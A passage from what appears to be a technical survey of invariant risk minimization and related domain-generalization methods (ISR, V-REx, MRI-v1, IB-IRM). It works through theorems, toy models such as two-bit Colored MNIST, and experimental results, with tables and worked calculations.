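The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariances and needs only two environments. Within a class, the invariant features have the same covariance in both environments. If the variance of the spurious features differs, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other leaves only the spurious part, which spans all dₛ spurious dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the environments with variances 1 and 2 are enough to remove both spurious dimensions without the third.

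Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extended the approach to more classes and to regression. Each class has its own set of averages, so with k classes, each environment after the first can reveal up to k new spurious directions. They also point out that the two classes in the original binary model have exactly opposite means, so the second class adds no information. Without that symmetry, about half as many environments are enough.

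In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a less regular model, in which the spurious covariance in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. Their algorithm splits the environments into groups and uses a new group in each round. Each round keeps the largest set of remaining feature directions whose covariance within a class matches across the group, and discards the rest. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, and removing a thousand takes about ten rounds.

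Chen and colleagues also proved that, even with the extra randomness, IRM can fail when there are at most dₛ environments and the spurious means are linearly independent. In that case, some non-zero predictor uses only spurious features and still satisfies the constraint. As in regression, each environment restricts such predictors to an ellipsoid through the origin. A theorem from topology implies that these ellipsoids normally meet in an even number of points. Since they meet at the origin, they must also meet at a non-zero point.

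| Method | What it compares across environments | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Best classifier on the features | dₛ + 2 for a general guarantee |
| ISR-Mean | Average input in one class | dₛ + 1 |
| ISR-Multiclass, k classes | Average input in each class | dₛ/k, rounded up, plus 1 |
| ISR-Cov | Covariance of inputs within a class | 2 |
| Iterative feature matching | Covariance within a class, in several rounds | In proportion to log dₛ, apart from further logarithmic factors |

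In these models the linear threshold comes from IRM's objective, but the other methods rely on a stronger assumption. They require the distribution of the invariant features given the label to stay fixed across environments, whereas IRM requires only that the label's average given the features stay fixed. If one country has a different mix of cattle breeds, the average cow's shape changes, and ISR-Mean would treat shape as spurious even though it still identifies a cow equally well.

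The methods also differ in how much they depend on the structure of the model. Chen and colleagues mention that a simple algorithm needs only a constant number of environments in their model too, but they call it "extremely brittle". On simulated Gaussian data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. On handwritten digits with an added row of spurious noise, its first stage would not have extracted features that predict the label, so Chen and colleagues instead tested versions of CORAL, an existing method that matches feature means and covariances while training the classifier. Matching at several layers of the network worked better than matching only at the last layer.

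### Environments sampled at random

The results so far allow the spurious features to change arbitrarily in test environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead draw training environments at random from a population and look for a classifier whose error is at most τ in nearly all other environments from that population. They assume only that some classifier in the chosen class has error at most τ − α in every environment in the population, where α is a safety margin.

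The number of environments needed is proportional to the domain shattering dimension, apart from logarithmic factors, and a method that minimises the largest training error achieves this number. The dimension is the size of the largest set of environments that the classifiers can split in every possible way. This means that for each subset, some classifier has error below τ − α in that subset and above τ in all the other environments of the set. If the dimension is large, doing well in the environments seen so far is weak evidence of doing well in the rest.

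Dwork and colleagues also show that the domain shattering dimension is at most of order d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For some problems it is that large. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one, so the worst case again grows in proportion to the number of features. The domain shattering dimension can be much smaller if the environments resemble one another.

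This guarantee doesn't require the classifier to drop spurious features. If the background matches the animal in 99% of the population's environments, a classifier that relies on it can satisfy the guarantee and still fail in the remaining 1%. Dwork and colleagues' result suits a hospital network that expects new hospitals to resemble a random draw from existing ones, but it doesn't protect against a deliberate reversal of the correlation.

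How much data each environment must supply is less settled. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for ERM of A/m + B samples per environment, where m is the number of environments. With losses between 0 and 1, a target error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, A is about 600, so the first term is 300 samples for two environments and 6 for a hundred. However many environments there are, each still requires at least B samples, and B grows with the VC dimension.

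However, the derivation assumes that one classifier trained on all the data fits the environments, on average, at least as well as separate classifiers trained on each. This is false when the environments need different classifiers. If two environments have the same inputs but opposite labels, separate classifiers can label every input correctly, but any single classifier is wrong half the time, however much data it is trained on. The formula therefore does not establish how many samples are enough when spurious correlations differ between environments.

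*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) still lists how many environments and samples IRM needs as an open problem, especially for nonlinear models.

### When finding the invariant features is too slow

Even with enough environments and data, an algorithm may be unable to find the invariant features in a reasonable time. Gu and colleagues showed that deciding whether an informative invariant subset of variables exists is NP-hard, even with two environments whose covariances are known exactly, so more samples would not help. The difficulty remains when there is at most one such subset, so it does not come from having to choose among many solutions.

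Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The puzzle is to determine whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause joins three conditions with "or". Seven of the eight true-or-false combinations of three conditions satisfy a clause. For each clause, the proof creates one input variable for each of those seven combinations. It also adds one extra input for the whole puzzle, so ten clauses become 71 inputs.

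In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and every regression coefficient is 1. In the second, inputs that stand for contradictory choices are correlated, which changes their coefficients. Gu and colleagues set the remaining covariances so that a subset has the same coefficients in both environments only if it contains the extra input and one choice per clause, and no two choices contradict each other. Finding an invariant subset therefore solves the puzzle.

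Approximating an invariant predictor is no easier in the worst case, because a fast algorithm that always came close enough would also solve 3SAT. This holds even if the allowed error shrinks as slowly as any fixed negative power of the number of inputs. The theorem is about choosing among given variables, but IRM can also combine them into new features, so the result does not directly settle how hard IRM's problem is.

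Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is fast under extra assumptions. It minimises

half the average squared error + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the coefficient on input j, γ is the penalty strength, and the weight wⱼ measures how much the predictions from that input vary across environments. In the simplest version, wⱼ comes from regressing Y on input j alone. This recovers the causes if they are uncorrelated with one another in every environment and every misleading input has an unstable coefficient. A more general version examines larger subsets of inputs, which relaxes the first assumption but takes longer. Checking subsets of every size takes exponential time again.

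The two-feature regression of Arjovsky and colleagues meets the conditions for the simplest version. The coefficient on X1 is stable, so its weight is zero, while the coefficient on X2 changes slightly, which gives it a weight of about 0.061. The penalty removes X2 completely once γ reaches about 245, whereas IRMv1 keeps some of X2 at any finite penalty strength. This is because the first penalty grows in proportion to the size of the coefficient on X2, so it still pushes that coefficient towards zero when it is very small, while the IRMv1 penalty becomes almost flat near zero.

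## Predictors that pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant (2021)

Most of the failures so far involved too few environments, or environments that differed in an unhelpful way. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more environments may not fix, because it comes from IRMv1's test, which is weaker than full IRM's. The IRMv1 test checks only whether multiplying the predictor's output by a constant would improve it. In the Gaussian regressions, the two tests are equally strict because the average label given the prediction is always a multiple of the prediction. With other data, a predictor can pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant.

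### The two-bit environments

In the reduced form of Colored MNIST that Kamath and colleagues use, the label and both bits take the values 1 and −1:

- The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The digit X1 equals Y with probability 1 − α and −Y otherwise.
- The colour X2 equals Y with probability 1 − β and −Y otherwise.

The two bits err independently. The label noise α is the same in every environment, while β changes.

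The full IRM problem can be solved by checking every case, because there are only four possible inputs. A representation sorts the inputs into groups, and the average label within each group must not depend on β. Of the 15 possible groups, five meet this condition: the two in which the digit has a given value, the two in which the bits agree or differ, and the group of all four inputs. For the squared error, this leaves two invariant predictors, the null predictor and the digit rule (1 − 2α)·X1. IRM selects the digit rule because its risk is lower, and any two environments with different values of β are enough for this result.

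### All the solutions of the scalar test

For the squared error, a predictor f has zero IRMv1 penalty when the average of f² equals the average of f·Y in every environment. The problem is symmetric, so a natural choice is an odd predictor, whose output changes sign when both bits do. Two numbers describe it: its output u when both bits are 1, and its output v when the digit is 1 and the colour is −1.

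Let r = 1 − 2α and s = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. The bits agree with probability (1 + rs)/2, and the zero-penalty condition becomes

u² + v² − r(u + v) + s(u − v)(r(u + v) − 1) = 0.

Only s changes between environments. If the equation holds for two values of s, the coefficient of s and the sum of the remaining terms must both be zero. So either u = v or u + v = 1/r = 1/(1 − 2α), and in both cases u² + v² = r(u + v).

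If u = v, the solutions are u = 0, the null predictor, and u = r, the digit rule. If u + v = 1/r, the remaining equation becomes u² + v² = 1, so the solutions lie where a straight line meets a circle. The line reaches the circle only if r² is at least 1/2. For α below one half, this means

α ≤ (2 − √2)/4 ≈ 0.146.

At this value, the line touches the circle at the digit rule. Below this value, there are two extra solutions, both of which use colour. Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper, derived this closed form after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so the problem could not have appeared there.

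With α = 0.1, the digit rule outputs 0.8 whenever the digit is 1. The extra solutions are (u, v) = (0.9557, 0.2943) and its mirror image (0.2943, 0.9557), which uses colour the wrong way round. Comparing the first of these with the average label shows that it is not invariant:

| Input | Output | Average label, β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, colour 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
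| Digit 1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In every column, the output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they differ. Multiplying all outputs by a number slightly below 1 would reduce one error and increase the other, and the effects on the risk would cancel exactly. A classifier that adjusted the two outputs separately would remove both errors, but it would be nonlinear in the scalar output and would need different adjustments in each environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that using several features with a linear classifier on top admits exactly the same predictors as the scalar version.

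### When IRMv1 selects a false solution

Kamath and colleagues take β = 0.2 and 0.25 as the training environments and β = 0.9 as the test environment. The risks below are half the mean squared error, as in their paper:

| Predictor | Output when bits agree / differ | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 / 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1, infinite strength | 0.956 / 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
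| IRM | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Null predictor | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

They report 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the outputs they list for it give 0.30, though the order of the methods is the same with either value. IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment even though the digit is the stronger feature in both training environments. As the penalty strength rises from zero to infinity, the weight on colour, (u − v)/2, increases from 0.25 to 0.33. The digit rule doesn't minimise the IRMv1 objective at any penalty strength, because the false solution also has zero penalty and a lower training risk.

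ERM, IRMv1 and IRM make the same decisions and differ only in confidence. Their outputs all have the same sign as the digit, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment. When the colours reverse, however, IRMv1 is most confident on inputs where the digit and the colour agree, and half of those predictions are wrong.

A false solution does harm only if its training risk is lower than that of the digit rule. The first false solution has risk 1/4 − s(u − v)/4, compared with (1 − r²)/2 for the digit rule, so IRMv1 selects it when the average of s over the training environments exceeds r·√(2r² − 1). This happens when the average β is below 0.288 for α = 0.1, or below 0.146 for α = 0.05, so IRMv1 can select the false solution even when colour is wrong more than twice as often as the digit. As α approaches 0.146, IRMv1 selects the false solution for almost any average β below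 one half, but the false solution becomes almost identical to the digit rule.

More environments do not remove the false solutions, although counting equations and unknowns suggests that a third should. Every further equation is a combination of the first two, so a predictor that passes at two values of β passes at all of them. Adding environments can change only which solution has the lowest average risk. With α = 0.1, IRMv1 selects the digit rule if the average β lies between 0.288 and 0.712, and the mirror-image solution if the average is higher. The 2019 theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not apply, because randomly flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it.

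The problem occurs with cross-entropy as well as squared error. For cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues report false solutions when α is below 0.077. Solving the equations exactly gives a slightly higher limit of about 0.083, where (1 − 2α)·log((1 − α)/α) = 2. With α = 0.05, the digit rule assigns a probability of 95% to the label the digit suggests. The false solution assigns that label 99.3% when the colour agrees and 71.2% when it does not, and has a lower loss than the digit rule if the average β is below about a quarter.

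### Neural networks on the modified Colored MNIST

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on Colored MNIST images because a neural network may misclassify some digits and its training may not reach the best solution. They used the squared error and the IRM paper's network design. The IRM paper had tuned IRMv1 on the test environment, so they looked at the whole spread of results from 100 runs with random settings.

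With the original label noise of 25%, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With 10% noise, the two methods did about equally well. For both methods, the run with the best training objective did about as well as the null predictor in the test environment. The network results thus confirm that IRMv1 loses its advantage, but not the prediction from the exact solutions that it becomes worse than ERM.

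Kamath and colleagues then brought the setup closer to the two-bit model by giving the network separate branches for the greyscale image and the colour. They also swapped the roles of the two features, making the colour stable and the digit spurious. IRMv1's disadvantage compared with ERM was clearest in this version.

A network can also pass the IRMv1 test by fitting the training data well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the derivative can change as the output is rescaled. A representation that relies on spurious features therefore has a small penalty whenever its training loss is small enough.

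Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution. They can then extrapolate it to unseen environments with negative weights, as MM-REx does with risks, or add its variance across environments. But a per-example penalty is positive even for a correct predictor when labels are noisy. In the two-bit model with α = 0.1, it equals 0.23 for the digit rule and zero for the null predictor, and it decreases steadily as the digit rule's output shrinks. A strong penalty would therefore push the output towards zero, whatever its effect on the use of colour.

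### Why V-REx succeeds here

V-REx requires the risks to be equal, and in this model that is enough to remove colour. For an odd predictor, twice the risk is

1 + (u² + v²)/2 − r(u + v) + s(u − v)(r(u + v)/2 − 1).

Two environments have equal risks if u = v or u + v = 2/r. Every predictor with u + v = 2/r has a risk of at least (1/r² − 1)/2, which is higher than the digit rule's (1 − r²)/2. With α = 0.1, the two values are 0.28 and 0.18. V-REx therefore selects the digit rule at infinite penalty strength.

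The same result holds for predictors that are not odd, and for cross-entropy. The risk of any fixed predictor is a linear function of β, so if it is equal at two values of β, it is equal at all values, including β = 0.5. At that value, colour is pure noise, and no predictor has a lower risk than the digit rule. The digit rule has equal risks everywhere, so it is the best predictor that satisfies the constraint. The argument requires α to be the same in every environment, since otherwise the digit rule's risks would differ.

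*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties as polynomials in the weight of a single feature. When the weight is small, the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the average squared covariance between the feature and the label. The V-REx penalty is proportional to the variance of that covariance across environments, if the null predictor has the same risk in all of them. In the two-bit example, the digit's covariance with the label is 0.8 in both environments, while the colour's is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The IRMv1 factor is therefore 0.64 for the digit and 0.305 for the colour, so near the null predictor IRMv1 penalises the stable feature, the digit, more heavily. The V-REx factor is zero for the digit and 0.0025 for the colour.

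Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine the two penalties and prove that the only odd predictors satisfying both constraints in this family are the null predictor and the digit rule. On Colored MNIST images with α = 0.1 and the same two training environments, they measured test accuracies of 73.3% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv1 and 82.9% for V-REx, averaged over ten runs. These results agree only loosely with the theory, since the exact solutions of all three methods would score 90%. The differences in accuracy must come from imperfect training or imperfect digit recognition.

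V-REx needs a large penalty strength when the environments are similar, because its penalty shrinks with the square of the difference in β. When β is 0.2 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, a strength of 10,000 reduces the gap between u and v from 0.49 under ERM to about 0.09. With values of 0.2 and 0.21, a similar reduction would take a strength of about 250,000.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness on images with α = 0.25, where they kept β = 0.1 in one environment and varied it in the other. As the environments became more alike, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They attribute this to the vanishing variance of the risks and to noisy estimates of that variance from small batches. The noise probably matters more, because in the two-bit model the IRMv1 penalty on the ERM solution shrinks at the same rate as the variance.

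### Choosing between two invariant predictors

Even the full IRM problem can select the wrong predictor when there is more than one invariant feature. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two independent features, X1 and X2, which each take the values −1, 0 and 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and is −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

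In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, so either feature by itself gives an invariant predictor. Using both features breaks invariance because their interaction changes with θ. Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 possible groups of inputs by computer and found that an invariant predictor can use at most one of the two features.

The predictor based on X1 has a risk of 0.47 everywhere, and the one based on X2 has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects X2. But as θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always zero and uninformative about the label, so the risk approaches the null predictor's 0.5. The relation between X2 and the label has not changed, but X2 is informative less often.

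The differences in risk are small in this example, at most 0.015 in training and 0.03 in new environments, but the example still shows that IRM's constraint does not by itself minimise the worst-case risk. Requiring the joint distribution of the label and the features to be the same in all environments would exclude X2 and leave X1. However, no representation can meet that requirement if the label frequencies differ between environments, as when one country has more cows than another.

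### When invariance extends to unseen environments

In both examples, two environments are enough to find every predictor that satisfies full IRM's constraint across the whole family of environments. Kamath and colleagues asked when this holds more generally. Some assumption about the family is necessary, because an unrelated environment could always break an invariance found in training.

Their theorem assumes that a parameter θ determines each environment and that the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ. An analytic function equals a convergent power series around each point, so its values on a small interval determine it on any larger interval where it is analytic. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments from the family are enough for full IRM, because a predictor that is invariant across both is invariant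 across the whole family.

The proof compares the average label of each group of inputs at two parameter values. If a group's average varies within the family, the two averages are equal only on a set of parameter pairs with measure zero. There are finitely many groups, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

The result for IRMv1 is much weaker. It guarantees that predictors with zero penalty in training keep zero penalty throughout the family, but only if the training environments fill a set of positive measure, which requires infinitely many of them. The penalty depends on the exact output values, so there are infinitely many candidates to exclude instead of a finite list of groups. Even a predictor with zero penalty throughout the family may not be invariant, as the two-bit environments show. With infinitely many possible inputs, the theorem for full IRM also requires a set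 of positive measure, and Kamath and colleagues leave open whether finitely many environments could suffice.

Even if the probabilities change continuously across environments, a feature that is invariant in the observed environments may not be invariant in the rest. In the paper's counterexample, β rises from 0 to 0.3 while α stays at 0.1, and then α starts to rise while β stays at 0.3. This path is continuous but has a corner where α starts to rise. Someone who sees every environment before the corner, and none after it, would correctly find that the digit is invariant in those environments, but would have no sign that it stops being invariant after the corner.

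For full IRM, the theorem allows two almost identical environments because it assumes their probabilities are known exactly. With finite samples, small errors in the estimated probabilities can leave no useful predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. It is also hard to know whether a real collection of hospitals or countries belongs to an analytic family with a fixed set of parameters.

### Comparing the output with the label

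Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the false solutions to the way in which IRM compares environments. IRM never compares two environments directly. For the squared error, it requires the average label given the output o to equal o in each environment, and the averages then match because o is the same number everywhere. IRMv1 reduces this to

average of o·Y = average of o² in each environment.

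The right-hand side can now change between environments, so neither side has to stay the same. For the false solution with α = 0.1, both sides are 0.70 at β = 0.2, 0.67 at β = 0.25 and 0.24 at β = 0.9. Requiring only that the difference between the two sides be equal across environments still allows false solutions, and in the regression that Huh and Baidya analyse, the best of these has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

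Their alternative, MRI-v1, makes the average of o·Y itself equal across environments. MRI stands for "Mirror Reflected IRM", because the full version fixes the average output given the label instead of the average label given the output. In the two-bit model, the average of o·Y is (r(u + v) + s(u − v))/2, so the constraint forces u = v, and minimising the risk then gives the digit rule. The constraint is linear in the predictor's coefficients, so for linear models with a convex loss the problem stays convex and has no false local minima.

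Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all dₛ spurious dimensions from a linear predictor if there are at least dₛ + 1 environments and the average products of the spurious features with the label differ enough across environments. As with ISR-Mean, the invariant features contribute equally in every environment, so the constraint removes every spurious direction along which the environments differ. The theorem does not need Gaussian features or binary labels.

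They also tested the method on Colored MNIST with less label noise, training with cross-entropy at β = 0 and 0.2. They state that the noise was 10%, but their reference model, trained on data in which colour was uninformative, reached 94% accuracy, which would be impossible with 10% noise. The results fit a noise level of about 5%.

| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
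| Reference model | 0.22 | 0.24 | 94% |
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 90% |

The results for IRMv1 and MRI-v1 come from the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps adjusting an extra term until the model meets the constraint, so the penalty strength can stay moderate. With an ordinary penalty of strength 10,000, IRMv1 only matched the null predictor's loss of 0.69.

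If the noise was 5%, the two-bit model's false solution has a loss of 0.12 in training and 0.52 in the test environment, while the digit rule has a loss of 0.20 in both. IRMv1's losses are much closer to those of the false solution. Its accuracy does not show this because, as Huh and Baidya point out, a linear predictor in the two-bit model has the same accuracy in every environment as long as the digit has more weight than the colour.

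MRI-v1 avoids the false solutions by making a stronger assumption than IRM. It assumes that both the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features stay the same across environments. The 2019 regression violates this assumption. The average product with Y is σ² for X1 and 2σ² for X2, so with σ² = 10 and 20, only multiples of X2 − 2·X1 satisfy MRI-v1's constraint. The best multiple is zero, so MRI-v1 selects the null predictor, while IRMv1 finds the causal rule.

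Like IRM, the method needs inputs from different environments to overlap. Huh and Baidya found no gain in accuracy over ERM on two-class versions of VLCS and the camera-trap pictures, and they attribute this to a lack of overlap. MRI-v1 scored 71% on VLCS, compared with 75% for ERM, and 36% on the camera-trap pictures, compared with 39%. It reduced the test loss on VLCS from 0.92 to 0.64, but always giving both classes a probability of 50% would have given a loss of 0.69.

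## When the invariant features already determine the label (2021)

In the original Colored MNIST, colour improves predictions because the digit does not fully determine the label. In many other classification tasks, the invariant features do. People who label photographs as cows or camels look at the animal, so once its shape is known, the background adds no information about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that IRM can keep using the background in such tasks, however many environments there are.

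Invariant features are fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. This condition is written Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X), where Φ* extracts the invariant features. If the rest of the input adds information in at least one environment, the invariant features are only partly informative.

Which case applies depends on whether colour is related to the label noise, not on the noise alone. If labels flip at random and colour is unrelated to the flips, colour cannot help predict them, and the digit is still fully informative. In Colored MNIST, colour is a noisy copy of the label after flipping, so it carries information about the flips.

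### A spurious feature that costs nothing to use

Ahuja and colleagues give a small example. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label Y equals X1. X2 equals X1 with a probability p that is above one half and varies between environments. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

w1·X1 + w2·X2 ≥ (w1 + w2)/2.

Any classifier with w1 greater than |w2| classifies all four possible inputs correctly. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75. The score is 0 or 0.5 when X1 = 0, and 1 or 1.5 when X1 = 1. The error is zero in every environment, so no other classifier can do better and the IRM constraint holds. The V-REx penalty on these error rates is also zero. These results still hold if we add environments with other values of p.

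Using X2 is harmless here as long as X2 stays at 0 or 1, even if its correlation with the label reverses. But if X2 measures colour intensity and reaches 2 in a new environment, an input with X1 = 0 scores 1, and the classifier misclassifies it.

The example uses classification error as its loss, which makes the IRM constraint weak. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the constraint then implies only that the probability of Y = 1, given the representation, crosses one half at the same place in every environment. Cross-entropy is stricter when labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels in this example flip at random, ERM with cross-entropy gives X2 a weight of exactly zero, because the true probabilities depend only on X1 and a linear classifier can represent them. Without noise, the loss and both penalties approach zero as the weights grow, whether or not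 the classifier uses X2.

### Which new inputs a classifier can handle

The general theorems use a linear model. The label depends on which side of a hyperplane the invariant features Z1 lie on, and each label flips with a fixed probability q below one half, independently of all features. The input is an invertible linear mixture of Z1 and the spurious features Z2. The lowest possible worst-case error is q, and whether a method can reach it depends on the support of the features, meaning the set of values they can take.

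Theorem 2 describes when no method can succeed. Suppose the invariant features in training are bounded and lie at least some fixed distance from the hyperplane. If they can take any values in new environments, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some environment.

An example with two invariant features shows why. The first feature is 2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the second varies between −1 and 1 in both. The rules "the first feature is positive" and "the sum of the two is positive" both fit the training data perfectly. They give different labels at (1, −3), and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them, even if all spurious features are removed. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because numerical labels determine the slope and the same line continues outside the training range.

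Theorem 3 therefore assumes that the invariant features keep to their training support, and that the spurious features are bounded in training. It has two parts:

- If every combination of Z1 and Z2 in new environments also lies in the training support, both ERM and IRM reach the error q everywhere. Some of their solutions use spurious features, but harmlessly.
- If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, both methods fail. Only classifiers that ignore Z2 are safe, and neither objective prefers them to the others.

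The word "combination" corrects the version that Ahuja and colleagues published at NeurIPS, where the first part required only that Z1 and Z2 each stay within their own training support. That condition is too weak. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses only the background makes no training errors but fails on a cow on sand, even though cows and sand both appeared in training.

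### Compressing the representation

The repair adds the older information bottleneck principle, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. Entropy measures how much information a representation holds. In the two-feature example with p = 0.9, both features together take 1.47 bits and X1 alone takes 1 bit. X2 alone also takes 1 bit but gives 10% errors. X1 is therefore the smallest representation with no errors.

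Compression alone can favour a spurious feature when the invariant features are only partly informative about the label. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label depends on two random bits together, with some noise, and a spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than those two bits do. The spurious bit is also smaller, so only the invariance constraint excludes it.

Their method, IB-IRM, combines the two principles. Among invariant predictors whose average risk is below a threshold, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. IB-ERM does the same without the invariance constraint. Theorem 4 covers both kinds of task:

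- **Fully informative features, classification.** The invariant features satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3, and in training Z2 is a linear function of Z1 plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. IB-ERM and IB-IRM then succeed even if Z2 takes new values later, while ERM and IRM fail.
- **Partly informative features, regression.** With more than 2d environments in linear general position, where d is the number of input features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail.

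The first part works because a classifier that uses Z2 also passes on Z2's noise, and independent noise always raises the entropy of the output. The noise averages zero and never changes a correct decision in training, so removing it leaves every decision the same. The solution with the lowest entropy therefore gives Z2 no weight. The argument fails if Z2 is an exact copy of the invariant features, because there is then no noise to remove.

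The table lists the methods with a guarantee. All the classification rows require the invariant features to keep to their training support.

| Task | Invariant features | Spurious features in new environments | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | Within training support | All four |
| Classification | Fully informative | New values | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
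| Classification | Partly informative | Within training support | IRM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | Partly informative | New values | IB-IRM |
| Regression | Fully informative | Any values | All four |
| Regression | Partly informative | Any values | IRM, IB-IRM |

These guarantees apply to full IRM and need further conditions, such as enough environments. Kamath and colleagues found the false solutions to IRMv1 in a task with partly informative features.

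Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so the practical objective uses the variance of the representation, which sets an upper limit on its entropy:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ · Var(Φ)].

The variance term does more than keep the weights small. With the two features and the label coded as 1 and −1, the exponential loss, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, the variance penalty gives weights of about 0.52 on X1 and exactly 0 on X2. An ordinary penalty of the same strength on the squared weights gives 0.44 and 0.30. Increasing w2 slightly from zero reduces the loss but increases the variance penalty. Both changes are proportional to X2's correlation with X1, and they cancel at the best w1.

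ERM would also drop X2 in this example if training continued forever, but it does so very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that by the time IB-ERM has reduced the weight on X2 to 0.1% of the weight on X1, ERM's weight on X2 is still at least 9% of its weight on X1.

*DivIL* (2025) warns that strong penalties, such as IB-IRM's compression penalty, can cause "over-invariance", suppressing invariant features that seem minor in the training environments but would be useful elsewhere.

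### Experiments with the added penalty

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four methods on the small diagnostic problems of Aubin and colleagues and on several image collections. The numbers are test accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Invariant features | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cows and camels, 3 environments | Fully informative | 58 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, 6 environments | Fully informative | 63 | 54 | 98 | 57 |
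| Gaussian classification, 6 environments | Partly informative | 67 | 86 | 74 | 81 |
| Original Colored MNIST | Partly informative | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Ten-digit Colored MNIST, no label noise | Fully informative | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Camera traps, one new location | Fully informative | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | Fully informative | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

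The results mostly match the theory. IRMv1 helps most where the invariant features are partly informative, and the variance penalty helps most where they are fully informative. IB-IRM is less dependable than its guarantees suggest, since it lost nearly all its advantage on cows and camels with six environments. On the original Colored MNIST, all four methods scored only 16–19% when Ahuja and colleagues used training data instead of test data to choose the penalty strengths.

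Theorem 3 doesn't explain why ERM and IRMv1 fail on the ten-digit task. One training environment gives each digit its own colour, and the other assigns random colours to 10% of its images, so every digit appears in every colour. According to the theorem, both methods should therefore succeed given unlimited data. Limited data and incomplete training are more likely causes, because only about 4.5% of the training images have a colour that doesn't match the digit. The variance penalty also helps with these problems, but its 71.8% accuracy is far below the 99% of a model trained without the colour correlation.

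### How much data ERM and IRM need

Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training provides few environments and finitely many examples from each. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, which Ahuja co-wrote a year earlier, studies the shortage of examples. It analyses a version of IRM that minimises the training risk while keeping the weighted average of the squared IRMv1 derivatives below a limit ε. The analysis assumes that there are H candidate predictors, losses are at most L in size, and the derivatives are at most L′.

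The first comparison is under covariate shift, where ERM and IRM have the same solution with unlimited data. It assumes that every environment covers all inputs and that the best predictor is among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, each comes within ν of the lowest risk if the number of samples exceeds:

- **ERM:** (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)
- **IRM:** the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

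With a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ν = ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 14,000 samples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. The paper concludes that neither method has a clear advantage, but this depends on a loose constraint. If ε is 0.01, the bound for IRM rises to about 590,000. The comparison does not cover V-REx, which can still help under covariate shift.

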